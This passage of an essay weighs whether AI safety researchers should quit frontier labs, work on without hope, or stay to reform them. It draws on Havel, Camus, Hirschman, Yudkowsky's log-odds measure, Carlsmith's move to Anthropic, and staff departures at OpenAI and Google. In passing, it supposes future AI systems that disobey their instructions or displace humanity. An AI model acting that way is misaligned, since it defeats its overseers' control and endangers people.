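Another commenter asked Elmore what would happen if effective altruists left the labs all at once. She expected almost nothing to change inside the companies, whether or not they hired replacements, but she thought the AI safety movement outside them would be clearer about its message and less impotent. This answer limits her argument. By her account, a worker who quits takes very little labour away from the labs, and nearly all the benefit has to come from what she says and does afterwards, so someone who resigns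 and then says nothing achieves little.

One reader wondered why the companies pay such high salaries to people who make so little difference. Another answered that those people may do little for safety and still help a company make money. The argument that staying supports corrupt institutions depends on both being true, but this is hard to reconcile with Elmore's claim that their absence wouldn't matter.

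Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore at length and thought the advice overstated and probably harmful. He suggested that people who hope for jobs in AI policy have more reason to be careful about what they say than people who deal with the labs. He also said that the danger of silence is a reason for only some people to keep their distance from the labs. Experience at a lab can give a critic expertise and an audience. He believed that a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less effect on public debate if it had come from an unaffiliated group. Elmore considered such papers toothless and would rather rally the public against training ever larger models.

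They disagree mainly about how feasible international coordination is. Elmore believes that alignment is intractable but that countries can coordinate, and cites past treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Cotton-Barratt thinks that halting AI research would be harder than securing any of those treaties, because AI has enormous economic as well as military value. Elmore therefore has plenty of hope in the cause, and wants people to leave the labs because she thinks campaigning can succeed.

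She later applied the argument to herself and announced that she was giving up her Effective Altruism Forum account. She said it was hypocritical to tell lab employees that they couldn't change a company from within while she was trying to change effective altruism from within. She also told the forum's members that they should be ashamed of their complicity in what the labs do. Some readers objected that they agreed with her about the labs, and one had given PauseAI $30,000.

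Another former member of the effective altruist and rationalist communities wrote a sadder farewell. He had gone to two last gatherings, hoping to salvage something, and found that most people, when pressed a little, admitted they were after money and power. He left the group chats and ended many friendships. His evidence comes from personal encounters, and a commenter replied that most effective altruists don't work on AI and that those working directly on other causes are generally paid little. But his letter shows that the two kinds of hope can be separate. He wrote that he had kept his hope alive, and that if the future goes well, it will be in spite of the institutions he was leaving.

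### Havel's greengrocer and Rand's strike

The idea that unjust systems depend on the cooperation of people who don't believe in them is much older than these disputes. Václav Havel, the Czech playwright who later became president, gave a famous example in his 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless*. The manager of a greengrocer's shop in communist Czechoslovakia puts a sign in the window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" Neither he nor his customers care about the slogan. He displays it because everybody does and he would get into trouble otherwise. The sign shows that he is obedient, and thousands of signs like it make obedience seem normal. Havel concludes that the greengrocer is a victim of the system and also helps keep it going.

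One day the greengrocer stops putting up the sign. He starts saying what he thinks at political meetings, and the authorities move him to a warehouse on lower pay. Havel thinks his refusal matters far more than one missing sign would suggest, because it shows everyone else that a person can refuse.

Ayn Rand, whose idea of living money Salamon borrowed to explain burnout, called a related idea the sanction of the victim. In her 1957 novel *Atlas Shrugged*, the most productive people in America work for a society that exploits them, and they make this easier by accepting that they deserve it. The steelmaker Hank Rearden, on trial for an illegal sale of metal, refuses to offer a defence. He tells the judges that they can take his property by force, but he won't help them pretend that the trial is just. They fine him but suspend the fine. Other characters go further and disappear from their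 jobs, and the economy falls apart without them.

Both stories include a consideration that the sum in millionths leaves out. A single sign in a greengrocer's window has no measurable effect on a regime, yet Havel thinks displaying it is wrong because it means living a lie. A researcher who still repeats her company's account of itself to applicants after she has stopped believing it is in something like the greengrocer's position. She might object to repeating it, whatever its calculated effect.

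The comparison is limited because the greengrocer faces punishment if he refuses and does no good by complying, whereas the researcher is well paid, can resign, and may be doing useful work. Havel's story also doesn't specifically support resignation. The greengrocer doesn't choose to leave his shop, but loses his post because he stops displaying the slogan and starts to speak. Rand's strikers do leave, but their strike works only because nobody can replace them. If Elmore is right that the labs would barely notice the departures, a walkout there would not have the same effect.

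### The cause, the institution and the evidence

Even where the argument from support succeeds, it is a reason to stop supporting a particular institution, which people can do without leaving AI safety. Elmore, for example, left a community for a campaign, and Lightcone closed an office but kept a forum. The researcher in the worked example could take her skills to a government institute or a university. If she could lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 in a million there, with none of the harm, moving would be better than either staying or giving up.

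This reply is weaker if the corruption affects the whole field. Habryka told kave that he wished he could ignore the network and act on the world directly, but too much of what he was building depended on it. He also expected any new community he built to become entangled with the old one, because so few people think about the problem. Someone whose work depends on the same few funders and forums may find that changing employers helps less than they had hoped. Moving is more feasible now that governments and campaign groups also hire, although many of their staff come from the same circles.

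Calling an institution corrupt in Lessig's sense also requires evidence that something is drawing it away from its purpose. FTX is an easy case, since a jury convicted its founder of fraud. The charge against Anthropic is harder to prove. Habryka complained in 2023 that its plan relied on the character of leaders he couldn't assess, which is a reason for caution but not evidence of corruption. Elmore goes further and says that nothing, including its past promises, stops the company from developing ever larger models. But someone who thinks that a careful company at the frontier makes the others safer could see these models as part of the company's purpose.

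Insiders can also get the facts wrong. In the discussion of the closure, Habryka said that a prominent effective altruist he had once worked under had repeatedly traded integrity for prestige. Habryka had been close to the events, but after the two compared memories, he retracted some of the details. Both had come to believe that other people in the organisation had lied to them. Habryka kept most of his overall judgement. Someone who knows a lab only through friends and forum posts has more reason to check what they have heard before resigning over it.

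## The case for carrying on without hope

A researcher who trusts her employer may still expect her work to fail. *Fighting without hope*, which Akash wrote for people in this position, mainly argues that they can keep working. It describes Alice, who is optimistic, Bob, who expects to fail, and Carol, who expects to fail and also feels hopeless. All three work equally hard. If Carol can do that, effort requires neither epistemic hope (expecting to succeed) nor emotional hope (feeling hopeful).

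Akash knows real people like Bob and sometimes feels like Carol. One reader offered anarchists as another example, saying they have had no hope since 1936 and have never stopped fighting. A few real cases are enough to show that people can work without hope, but it would take studies of motivation to show how many can do it and for how long.

The examples also don't show that Carol ought to work. Some of the reasons Akash suggests she might have, such as uncertainty about the odds or having something to protect, would help to justify her effort. Others, such as habit or a wish to impress her friends, only explain it, and could just as easily keep her working on something impossible, such as a perpetual-motion machine. Akash doesn't claim that she ought to work, and tells readers that they don't have to fight. Akash also advises people whose motivation is low to ask whether they can learn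 something about their current plan from the feeling.

A commenter on the post recommended an older, tragic kind of heroism, in which the hero gets back up and loses anyway. He thought people should be ready to go down fighting even if it seems utterly irrational, because they can talk themselves into despair, and a firm commitment can keep them working until they learn something new or a better strategy appears. This argument applies only if waiting might help. The same commitment could also keep someone in a harmful project, so people who make it should decide beforehand what evidence would lead them to give it up.

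### Death with dignity

In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. Because people struggle to stay motivated when doubling the chance of survival only takes it from 0% to 0% (after rounding), he suggested that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the log odds of survival.

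The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A 50% chance gives odds of 1, and a 1% chance gives odds of 1/99. The log odds are the logarithm of that number. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is a bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds. In the notation used earlier, where *p₀* is the chance of success without a person's work and *p₁* the chance with it, the person adds

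log₂[*p₁*/(1 − *p₁*)] − log₂[*p₀*/(1 − *p₀*)] bits.

When the chance of survival is small, doubling it adds about one bit of dignity. Someone who raises the chance from 0.001% to 0.002% therefore earns about as much dignity as someone who raises it from 0.1% to 0.2%, and has a visible achievement to be proud of.

Yudkowsky used "dying with dignity" to mean fighting on, not accepting death as the phrase usually implies. He measured dignity by the log odds of humanity's survival, which fighting a little longer improves slightly and giving up does not. He also ruled out pretending that things are going better than they are. Some people reason that they may as well assume their scheme will work, because everyone is doomed if it doesn't. Yudkowsky replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning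 for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being real.

This limits the earlier advice that a researcher should choose her work as if effort matters. She can assume that effort matters in general, but not also that her favourite method will work and that the leading company will adopt it. Yudkowsky expected that the worlds where humanity survives would contain people who kept facing the facts until something went unexpectedly right, and who could then use it.

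Desperate people may also think that the stakes excuse lying or worse. Yudkowsky thought pessimism should make them less willing to do such things, because if no unethical plan would save the world, they would be giving up their ethics for nothing.

### The same gain at different odds

On Yudkowsky's log-odds measure, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds about 1.01 bits, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds about 0.06. The first improvement is nearly 18 times as large on that measure, but both add one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that means 80 million lives saved in expectation, whatever the starting point.

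A commenter on Akash's post confused these two measures. He rightly objected to rounding small contributions to zero, but he added that moving the chance from 5% to 5.0001% makes more of a difference than moving it from 51% to 51.0001%. This is true in bits, where the first change is about five times as large. But both changes raise the chance of survival by one in a million, or 8,000 lives in expectation, so someone who wants people to survive has no reason to prefer one over the other.

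The two situations may still differ in how much work it takes to gain that one in a million. Suppose a year of someone's work always adds the same small amount to the log odds. The gain in probability is then roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50% and 0.0099 when it is 1%. The same year of work therefore adds about 25 times as much to the chance of success at 50% as at 1%. For example, work that adds a tenth of a bit raises a 50% chance by about 1.7 percentage points and a 1% chance by about 0.07 percentage points.

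| Chance without the work | Chance with the work | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 10.64% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 51.73% | 1.73 |
| 90% | 90.61% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 99.07% | 0.07 |

On this assumption, pessimism weakens the case for working, the opposite of what the commenter claims. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this. He worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, because effort makes the most difference at those odds. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

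Nobody knows whether a year of work adds a fixed amount to the log odds. The chance may be low partly because few people have tried, in which case the next person could add more than usual. The eleventh volunteer on the downstream levee raised the chance of saving it from 5% to 8%, adding about 0.72 bits, far more than one extra volunteer could add to a crew of 2,000. A gain 25 times smaller can also be worth having. A year's work that would save 8,000 lives in expectation at even odds would still save about 320 at 1%.

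### Changing beliefs or goals

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes three ways to keep low odds of survival from leading people to do nothing. They can change their psychology so that low odds no longer discourage them, which is ideal but very hard, according to the post. They can change their beliefs and persuade themselves that something they do will make survival likely. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky suggests, from survival to raising the log odds of survival.

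Changing either beliefs or goals can lead people to choose the wrong action. The post argues that changing beliefs is riskier because one false belief leads to others. A researcher who convinces herself that her method will probably work may also have to believe that AI will develop slowly and that companies will be careful, and she will then make worse predictions about both. If she changes her goal instead, she can keep her beliefs about the world as they are. The post compares her to soldiers who face terrible odds and resolve to fight to the death, without telling themselves that a miracle will save them.

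For most choices the new goal does no harm, because whatever raises the log odds also raises the chance of survival. But when a plan is a gamble, the plan with the highest average gain in log odds may not give the best chance of survival. Suppose that chance is now 1%. A cautious plan would raise it to 2%, a gain of 1.01 bits. A bold plan is equally likely to raise it to 10% or lower it to 0.1%. The bold plan would gain 3.46 bits if it went well and lose 3.33 if it went badly, for an average gain of 0.06 bits. Someone trying to earn the most bits on average would choose the cautious plan, even though the bold plan gives humanity an overall chance of 5.05%, more than twice as high. She can avoid this mistake by working out the overall chance of survival under each plan before converting anything into bits.

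Measuring progress in bits can also mislead someone choosing between causes. Raising humanity's chance of surviving AI from 1% to 2% adds more bits than raising its chance of surviving some other danger from 50% to 55%, although the second change adds five times as many percentage points. Log odds may help people feel that their work counts, but they should choose what to work on by how much it raises the probability of survival.

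The post uses "hope" to mean the second option, persuading oneself that success is likely. But on the standard philosophical account, one can hope for success without believing it is likely, and Jeffrey Ladish defends something close to that kind of hope in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*.

He accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found the phrase depressing because it made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit her losses usually just loses more slowly. She does better to work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and play so that she wins if she draws one. She keeps trying until the game is over, even though she knows she will probably lose.

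Ladish didn't want people to bet everything on an unlikely scheme, but he thought they could reasonably work on one unlikely part of a plan if any successful plan would need that part. They could also spend most of their time looking for outs (ways they might still succeed), for instance by searching for new alignment strategies, finding talented researchers or working on policies that would give people more time. He didn't know of any outs, and was working on things he thought an out might require.

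Several readers saw a danger in the comparison. A Magic player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well. Someone who can think of only one way to delay AI may do something drastic without considering that other people might have better ideas. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to their outs and often working at cross-purposes. Another pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many helpful ones.

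Ladish thought this was a legitimate concern, but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example isn't very reassuring, since the attack killed more than a dozen people. His better reply was that too few people were trying to make good plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had hurt their motivation.

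A defender of Yudkowsky's phrase suggested that it helps people choose when every plan seems to have no chance. They may not be able to tell which of two plans makes survival more likely, but still sense that one is more dignified. How well this works depends on how good their sense of dignity is. Ladish was very confident that the phrase was bad for him but much less confident that his own phrase would suit everyone, which seems the right attitude to advice about motivation.

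### What MIRI did

MIRI has had to decide what to do after losing hope in its own plans. It began an ambitious research programme in 2017, but by December 2020 Soares judged that it had largely failed, and MIRI spent much of the next two years looking for something better. The title of the "Death with Dignity" essay announced a new strategy for MIRI, and some readers took the essay for a surrender. Another member of staff explained that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere, and that MIRI didn't require its researchers to share it. In a survey the year before, the five who replied had put the chance of a bad outcome from AI at between 66% and 98%.

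MIRI moved towards policy and communication in 2023, when the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. When it explained the change in early 2024, it still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. People who expect to fail can always reason this way, by comparing the available plans instead of asking whether any of them is promising. MIRI now aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

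By the end of 2025 the institute had about seven full-time people working on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and a separate governance team. That team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using current, safe systems. MIRI also ran its first fundraiser in six years. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million towards a $6 million target, and two more large donations followed, one for $10 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

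Soares spent a decade on the technical problem. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview in a Brazilian magazine, describes his book with Yudkowsky as the point when he gave up on that approach. He now wants the United States and China to track advanced AI chips as they would nuclear material. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* reported that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%. He hasn't paid into his pension for ten years, but he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and says he does everything he can to prevent it.

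MIRI is therefore no longer a clear example of working without hope, if it ever was one. In its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) called the default outcome lethal but the situation "not hopeless". By late 2026 it was writing that a global conversation about AI had begun, and it gave away 1,000 copies of the book to celebrate "still being alive and fighting". Its staff kept going partly by abandoning a plan that wasn't working. If they had thought loyalty to the cause meant sticking to their research programme, they would have been less ready when public opinion changed.

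It is uncertain whether the new plan helps. MIRI reported that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but no government has adopted the halt MIRI wants. One reader of the 2024 announcement predicted that the change would do more harm than good, because MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical research.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether persisting is futile. When a potential donor asked how to judge MIRI's record, an employee said that the failed research push had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. This could well be true, since a good bet can fail, but people could say the same about any failed project. Donors therefore also need to know what evidence would persuade MIRI that its present bet was a bad one. MIRI did abandon its 2017 programme, which is some reassurance that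 such evidence exists.

### Reasons that depend less on success

MIRI carries on because it thinks its work might succeed. Philosophers have looked for reasons to persevere that depend less on the chance of success. But a reason that depends too little on results could justify any futile or harmful project.

Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defend persistence in a way that stays fairly close to the evidence. In their 2019 article *Grit*, they observe that people often abandon difficult goals because setbacks make them lose confidence in succeeding. The setbacks are real evidence, but people who achieve difficult things usually fail many times first, and anyone who took each failure at face value would quit too early. Morton and Paul therefore argue that a person pursuing a long and difficult goal can reasonably require more evidence than a detached observer would before concluding that she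 will fail. For example, a novelist with ten rejections may still believe her book will succeed when a stranger would bet against it.

This argument can't justify every futile project, because the evidence eventually becomes too strong. Morton and Paul accept that many displays of grit are irrational, and they think whether grit is rational depends partly on a person's circumstances. Their argument gives people a reason to be slow to lose epistemic hope, so it is less help to people like Carol, who have already lost it. It also fits the novelist better than the AI safety researcher. The novelist may succeed on her next attempt because she learned from the last one, but a researcher's persistence won't by itself make a rival company more careful. Grit also has no bearing on whether a goal is good, and a fraudster with grit does more harm than one who gives up easily.

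In *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942), Albert Camus describes how the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a rock up a hill for ever, and how it rolls back down each time. Sisyphus knows he will never succeed. Camus thinks Sisyphus can defy the gods by facing this knowledge without hoping for a better future, and that the struggle itself is enough to make him happy.

If the struggle itself is enough for Sisyphus, as Camus claims, it would be enough whatever he was pushing, and a researcher could find the same satisfaction in pushing a rock. Unlike Sisyphus, she is also free to leave. Camus explains how someone might live well with hopeless work they can't escape, but he doesn't give anyone a reason to choose hopeless work over something more useful.

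His novel *The Plague* (1947) gives a better reason. Dr Rieux treats the sick in a quarantined city, although he regards the plague as one long defeat and knows that he can't save most of his patients. He does it because it is his job and they need him. He can relieve a patient's pain even if the patient dies, so his work isn't futile. Some AI safety work is like this. A researcher who stops a model from helping a fraudster has helped the fraudster's intended victims, even if AI later kills everyone. But a researcher who works only on controlling a future superintelligence may help nobody unless she succeeds.

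Camus himself worried that defiance could turn harmful. In *The Rebel* (1951) he criticised revolutionaries who justified murder by the better world they expected to build, and argued that rebellion must respect limits. So he would not approve of a project simply because people pursued it bravely against the odds. But that conclusion depends on his view of how people should treat each other, and doesn't follow from the value of struggle alone.

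Václav Havel described a kind of hope that doesn't depend on forecasts. In *Disturbing the Peace*, a book of interviews from the mid-1980s, he defines hope as the certainty that something makes sense, however it turns out, and distinguishes it from optimism, the conviction that something will turn out well. Carol could have this kind of hope even though she lacks both kinds Akash describes.

Havel recalls a petition that Czech writers sent to the president in the 1970s, asking him to free political prisoners. The novelist Milan Kundera thought that such gestures mainly let the signatories show off their courage. The president didn't release anybody. But after serving their sentences, the prisoners told Havel that the petition had meant a great deal to them, because they knew that others had not forgotten them. The petition also helped restore some of the solidarity that the regime had broken.

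This shows that an action can fail at its stated aim and still be worth doing. But people can be certain that something makes sense and be wrong, as fanatics often are. The petition made sense because it was honest, hurt nobody and comforted people in prison, not because Havel was certain of it. A researcher can look for similar reasons in her own work. If she publicly explains a danger she believes in, she treats her listeners with respect even if governments ignore her. But if she builds a safety test that no company will use, she may find it much harder to give a reason for it other than the chance that it will help.

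Duty can also give someone a reason to act when success is unlikely. A lifeguard should swim out to a drowning child even if she will probably arrive too late, because she has accepted responsibility for the people in the water. Akash draws encouragement from Irena Sendler, a Polish social worker who helped smuggle Jewish children out of the Warsaw Ghetto. Sendler couldn't stop the Holocaust, but her work fully succeeded for each child she saved. In AI safety, one person's work more often makes a small difference to whether a single large effort succeeds, so her example most directly supports work that helps particular people along the way.

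A duty to try also assumes that trying could help. The lifeguard has no duty to swim out to a child she knows is already dead, and she must stay on the beach if her attempt would drown two other swimmers. Not everyone who understands the danger from AI has a lifeguard's duty, since many people could work on the problem. Someone who believes she ought to contribute could give money or a few evenings a month instead of her career.

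Other people carry on out of solidarity. The commenter who confused the two measures of progress made a better point when he wrote that most soldiers fight less for ideals than for the people beside them and for what their families expect. Someone who stays in AI safety because her colleagues rely on her has a reason that doesn't depend on the forecast. If she leaves, her colleagues may do worse work and lose heart. But soldiers on the wrong side fight for their friends too, so loyalty to colleagues can't show that the work they share is worth doing. If she concludes that the work is futile or harmful, she isn't obliged to stay, though she may owe her colleagues notice and an honest explanation.

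## The case for staying in a flawed institution to change it

Someone who has lost faith in an organisation can leave, put up with it, or stay and try to change it. Whether staying to change it makes sense depends on how much influence she has and whether her leaving would strengthen or weaken the people who remain.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When a firm, a party or a state gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he calls exit, or complain and press for change, which he calls voice. When people leave, the organisation loses money or members, so its managers learn that something is wrong, but not necessarily what. Voice takes more effort and may achieve nothing, but managers can learn from it what to fix.

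A believable threat to leave makes managers listen more carefully to complaints. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained the loudest, tend to go first. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad even though lorries were taking their business. The state covered the railways' losses, so managers hardly felt the missing revenue, and the customers most likely to complain had already switched to lorries.

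Ten researchers might want their company to delay a risky model. The delay would cost $15 million, and replacing each researcher would cost $2 million. If all ten threaten to resign together, the company could lose $20 million, so it has a financial reason to agree to the delay. But if four have already resigned one at a time, costing the company $8 million without changing its plans, the other six can threaten a loss of only $12 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the company releases the model.

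Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes members slower to leave. It gives voice time to work, and a threat to resign carries more weight when it comes from someone who plainly wants to stay. But members so loyal that they would never leave can't credibly threaten to resign.

Hirschman also saw how staying can go wrong. American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government almost never resigned in protest. James Thomson, a former official, had described how their colleagues "domesticated" them by treating each one as the resident critic. This eased the critic's conscience and let everyone else predict and discount his objections. Hirschman added that the more dangerous an organisation is, the easier it is to justify staying, because even a little influence over it seems worth having. A safety researcher who reasons like this will see every new danger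 as another reason to stay.

An institution's problems can still affect people who leave it. Parents who move their child to a private school still live among people who went to the public schools. A researcher who resigns from a frontier lab is still exposed to whatever it builds, so she has reason to keep pushing it to change from outside.

Exit and voice can also reinforce each other. In East Germany in 1989, people leaving in large numbers discredited the government and encouraged those who remained to speak out. Some protesters chanted "We want out" and others "We're staying here". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), a paper revisiting his book, Hirschman argued that the burden of voice can turn into a benefit, since people may find it rewarding to take part in a protest. That could matter to someone whose ordinary work no longer motivates her.

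Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that leaders respond not only to members who can leave easily but also to those who can't leave at all, because people who are stuck have reason to organise and can tell leaders where they have gone too far. He expects leaders to respond least to members between these extremes. Many lab employees are probably in that position, since they could easily find other work but would lose unvested shares.

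### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Carlsmith, a philosopher and former senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he puts the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and he thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the best plan he can describe relies on luck or on weaker AIs solving the problem. He writes that in a wiser world, no company would have permission to try to build it.

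Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the most useful thing he could do. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models, publish evidence of alarming behaviour, set an example in testing and support regulation with some authority. Carlsmith thinks the value of such actions outweighs the harm from Anthropic's part in speeding up the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, but notes that a fair comparison has to include what its staff would otherwise be doing.

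He might work at Anthropic even if it did more harm than good. Like kave in the exchange with Habryka, he thinks a person's work can do good inside a harmful institution. He knows people at organisations he considers worse than Anthropic whose work he thinks is useful and right.

Carlsmith also gives a reason his new job might matter less. Most of the risk of extinction from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't help with those. He gives this argument some weight but thinks the work is worth trying, partly because he has written about AI development from a distance for years and wants to see it up close. He accepts that he is adding to an unhealthy concentration of safety researchers at one company, and he published his reasons partly so that people wouldn't take his job as an endorsement.

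Before joining, he negotiated what he could say in public. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He would see being unable to do the public writing he wants as a strong reason to leave. He would also leave if he decided that joining had been a mistake, but he thinks the most likely reason is finding better work elsewhere.

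In the comments on the post, a reader asked why someone in this role would accept shares, since he might lose a lot of money by concluding that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering, because of what he could donate and because he cared about his own freedom and his family. Another Anthropic employee said he had never noticed the value of his shares affecting his advice, and a reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. One commenter thought that owning shares might help a person argue for caution inside the company, because colleagues would know she stood to lose money too, but that outsiders would find her more convincing if she owned none.

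Another commenter urged employees who share Carlsmith's views to press Anthropic's policy team, because its lobbying didn't seem to reflect those views. Someone else asked why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it. Carlsmith said he was still thinking about the condition on public support and might sign later. In his post, he writes much more about doing good work at Anthropic than about changing the company, so the post is a better argument for staying in a flawed institution than for expecting to reform it.

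### How much wrong to tolerate

In 2023 Habryka thought that if he was mainly strengthening a harmful network, he should stop. He later set a much higher bar for leaving. He had warned people not to acquire more power than they could keep on course, and many readers took this as a general warning against power. The next day he argued the other side in *Let goodness conquer all that it can defend*, using the hardest example he could find, the colonisation of North America. He thinks it was worth it, despite the Trail of Tears, the epidemics and the rapes, because it led to American democracy. He reasons that if letting colonisation happen was better than abandoning it, then a system can look very bad and people still can't be confident that they should leave it and build another.

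He doesn't claim the atrocities were just, and he thinks holding the settlers to account may have been the best use of a person's effort at the time. He also doesn't think everyone has to stay, since people can bear only so much and others can take over. But he tells those who leave not to mistake their "trauma and exhaustion for wisdom".

Many commenters objected to the example. Some said the atrocities had done nothing to bring about democracy. One compared the United States to a brilliant doctor whose parent had abused her as a child. A good friend would be glad she had survived the abuse, but wouldn't say it had been worth it. Another commenter questioned whether people who benefit from a conquest can judge it. If AIs displaced most of humanity and then polled themselves, trillions of them might approve.

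Someone could agree with Habryka about America and still learn little about whether to resign. He compares letting a whole project continue with stopping it, but one employee's resignation stops hardly anything. The employee also has choices that his comparison leaves out, such as joining a better organisation or campaigning for regulation. And one success, chosen in hindsight, doesn't show how often flawed institutions turn out well. His other example is OpenAI, whose founders wrote ambitious rules to keep it on course. As far as he can tell, those rules failed almost as soon as they were tested in practice.

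In the discussion, Habryka explained that the essay was partly about his own life. People around him were doing things that might help humanity get through the next century, but also really bad things, including research that makes AI more capable and conduct like that at FTX. He wondered how much of this to tolerate, and thought he had to tolerate some of it. When a commenter said that people should try to bring wrongdoers to justice, he replied that he had tried, and that if this isn't working, "you maybe want to think about quitting".

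This is more useful than the comparison with America, because an employee can check whether her efforts are working. She might reasonably decide whether to stay based more on how the lab responds to criticism than on how serious its faults are.

### Pessimism learned from older colleagues

People sometimes give up on speaking up to change an institution without having tried it. *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts* draws on conversations with about 100 people aged 30 or over who had worried about AI before it was fashionable. When they raised the danger, mainstream institutions ignored them or scoffed. At least 30 of them decided they couldn't trust such institutions, and the post argues that this attitude has spread to younger people who never had that experience.

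According to the post, the attitude comes partly from the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their fixed character instead of their circumstances. Officials who dismissed the risk when AI could do little may take it seriously now. The post suggests repeating, just as politely, an argument that failed five or ten years ago. It also suggests that young people who are told to give up consider whether things might go differently for them.

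The first commenter described this as experience rather than trauma, saying that young people in most causes expect to change large institutions and that most become more realistic after a few years. The commenter also thought the handling of Covid had justified some cynicism. The post's author answered that AI is changing faster than most causes, and that public discussion will change with it. Another participant had drawn the opposite lesson from Covid, because governments had been easier to influence than expected. Someone else complained that almost nobody in AI safety had tried to persuade the public, saying that the field had spent its money on research and so had little evidence that campaigning fails.

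In 2023, politicians listened more than MIRI had expected, which supports the author's view that public discussion can change. But several commenters doubted that friendlier talk would lead to better decisions. One suggested testing this by offering a sound argument that isn't yet respectable and seeing whether people answer it or dismiss it. A lab employee could try the same test on her managers before accepting a colleague's claim that they never listen.

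### What resignations, letters and pauses have changed

The clearest victory for employees of a frontier lab came in November 2023, but it did nothing to make the lab more cautious. OpenAI's board, whose duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days. Investors also wanted him back, so the employees were not solely responsible, but Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI could hardly have survived without them. Safety researchers who object to a model's release usually lack such broad support from their colleagues. Habryka considers OpenAI's lack of full-time directors one of the field's biggest mistakes, and recommends full-time trustees for the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

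Google's employees won a concession on military AI in 2018. Thousands of them signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The letter made a specific demand that Google had at first resisted, so the employees probably deserve much of the credit. But other companies continued the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its ban on building AI for weapons.

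It's unclear what Jan Leike achieved by leaving OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its superintelligence alignment team, which the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. He said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he called on OpenAI to put safety first. The company dissolved the team and, within two weeks, announced a safety committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee may have been a response to Leike, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and had other critics to answer. OpenAI lost Leike's research, but he continued it at Anthropic.

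That same month, public criticism led to a narrower change at OpenAI. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*, reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the previous month, had refused to sign. Within days OpenAI apologised and began releasing former employees from the promise. The people who spoke out almost certainly caused this, because OpenAI acted so quickly and changed what they had complained about. The change made later criticism easier, but it didn't affect how OpenAI trained or released its models.

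Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, is a weaker example of how resigning can change a company. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that he warned AI could kill everyone and that he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money may have made his warning more credible. But Anthropic had already paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, so his resignation can't have caused the pause.

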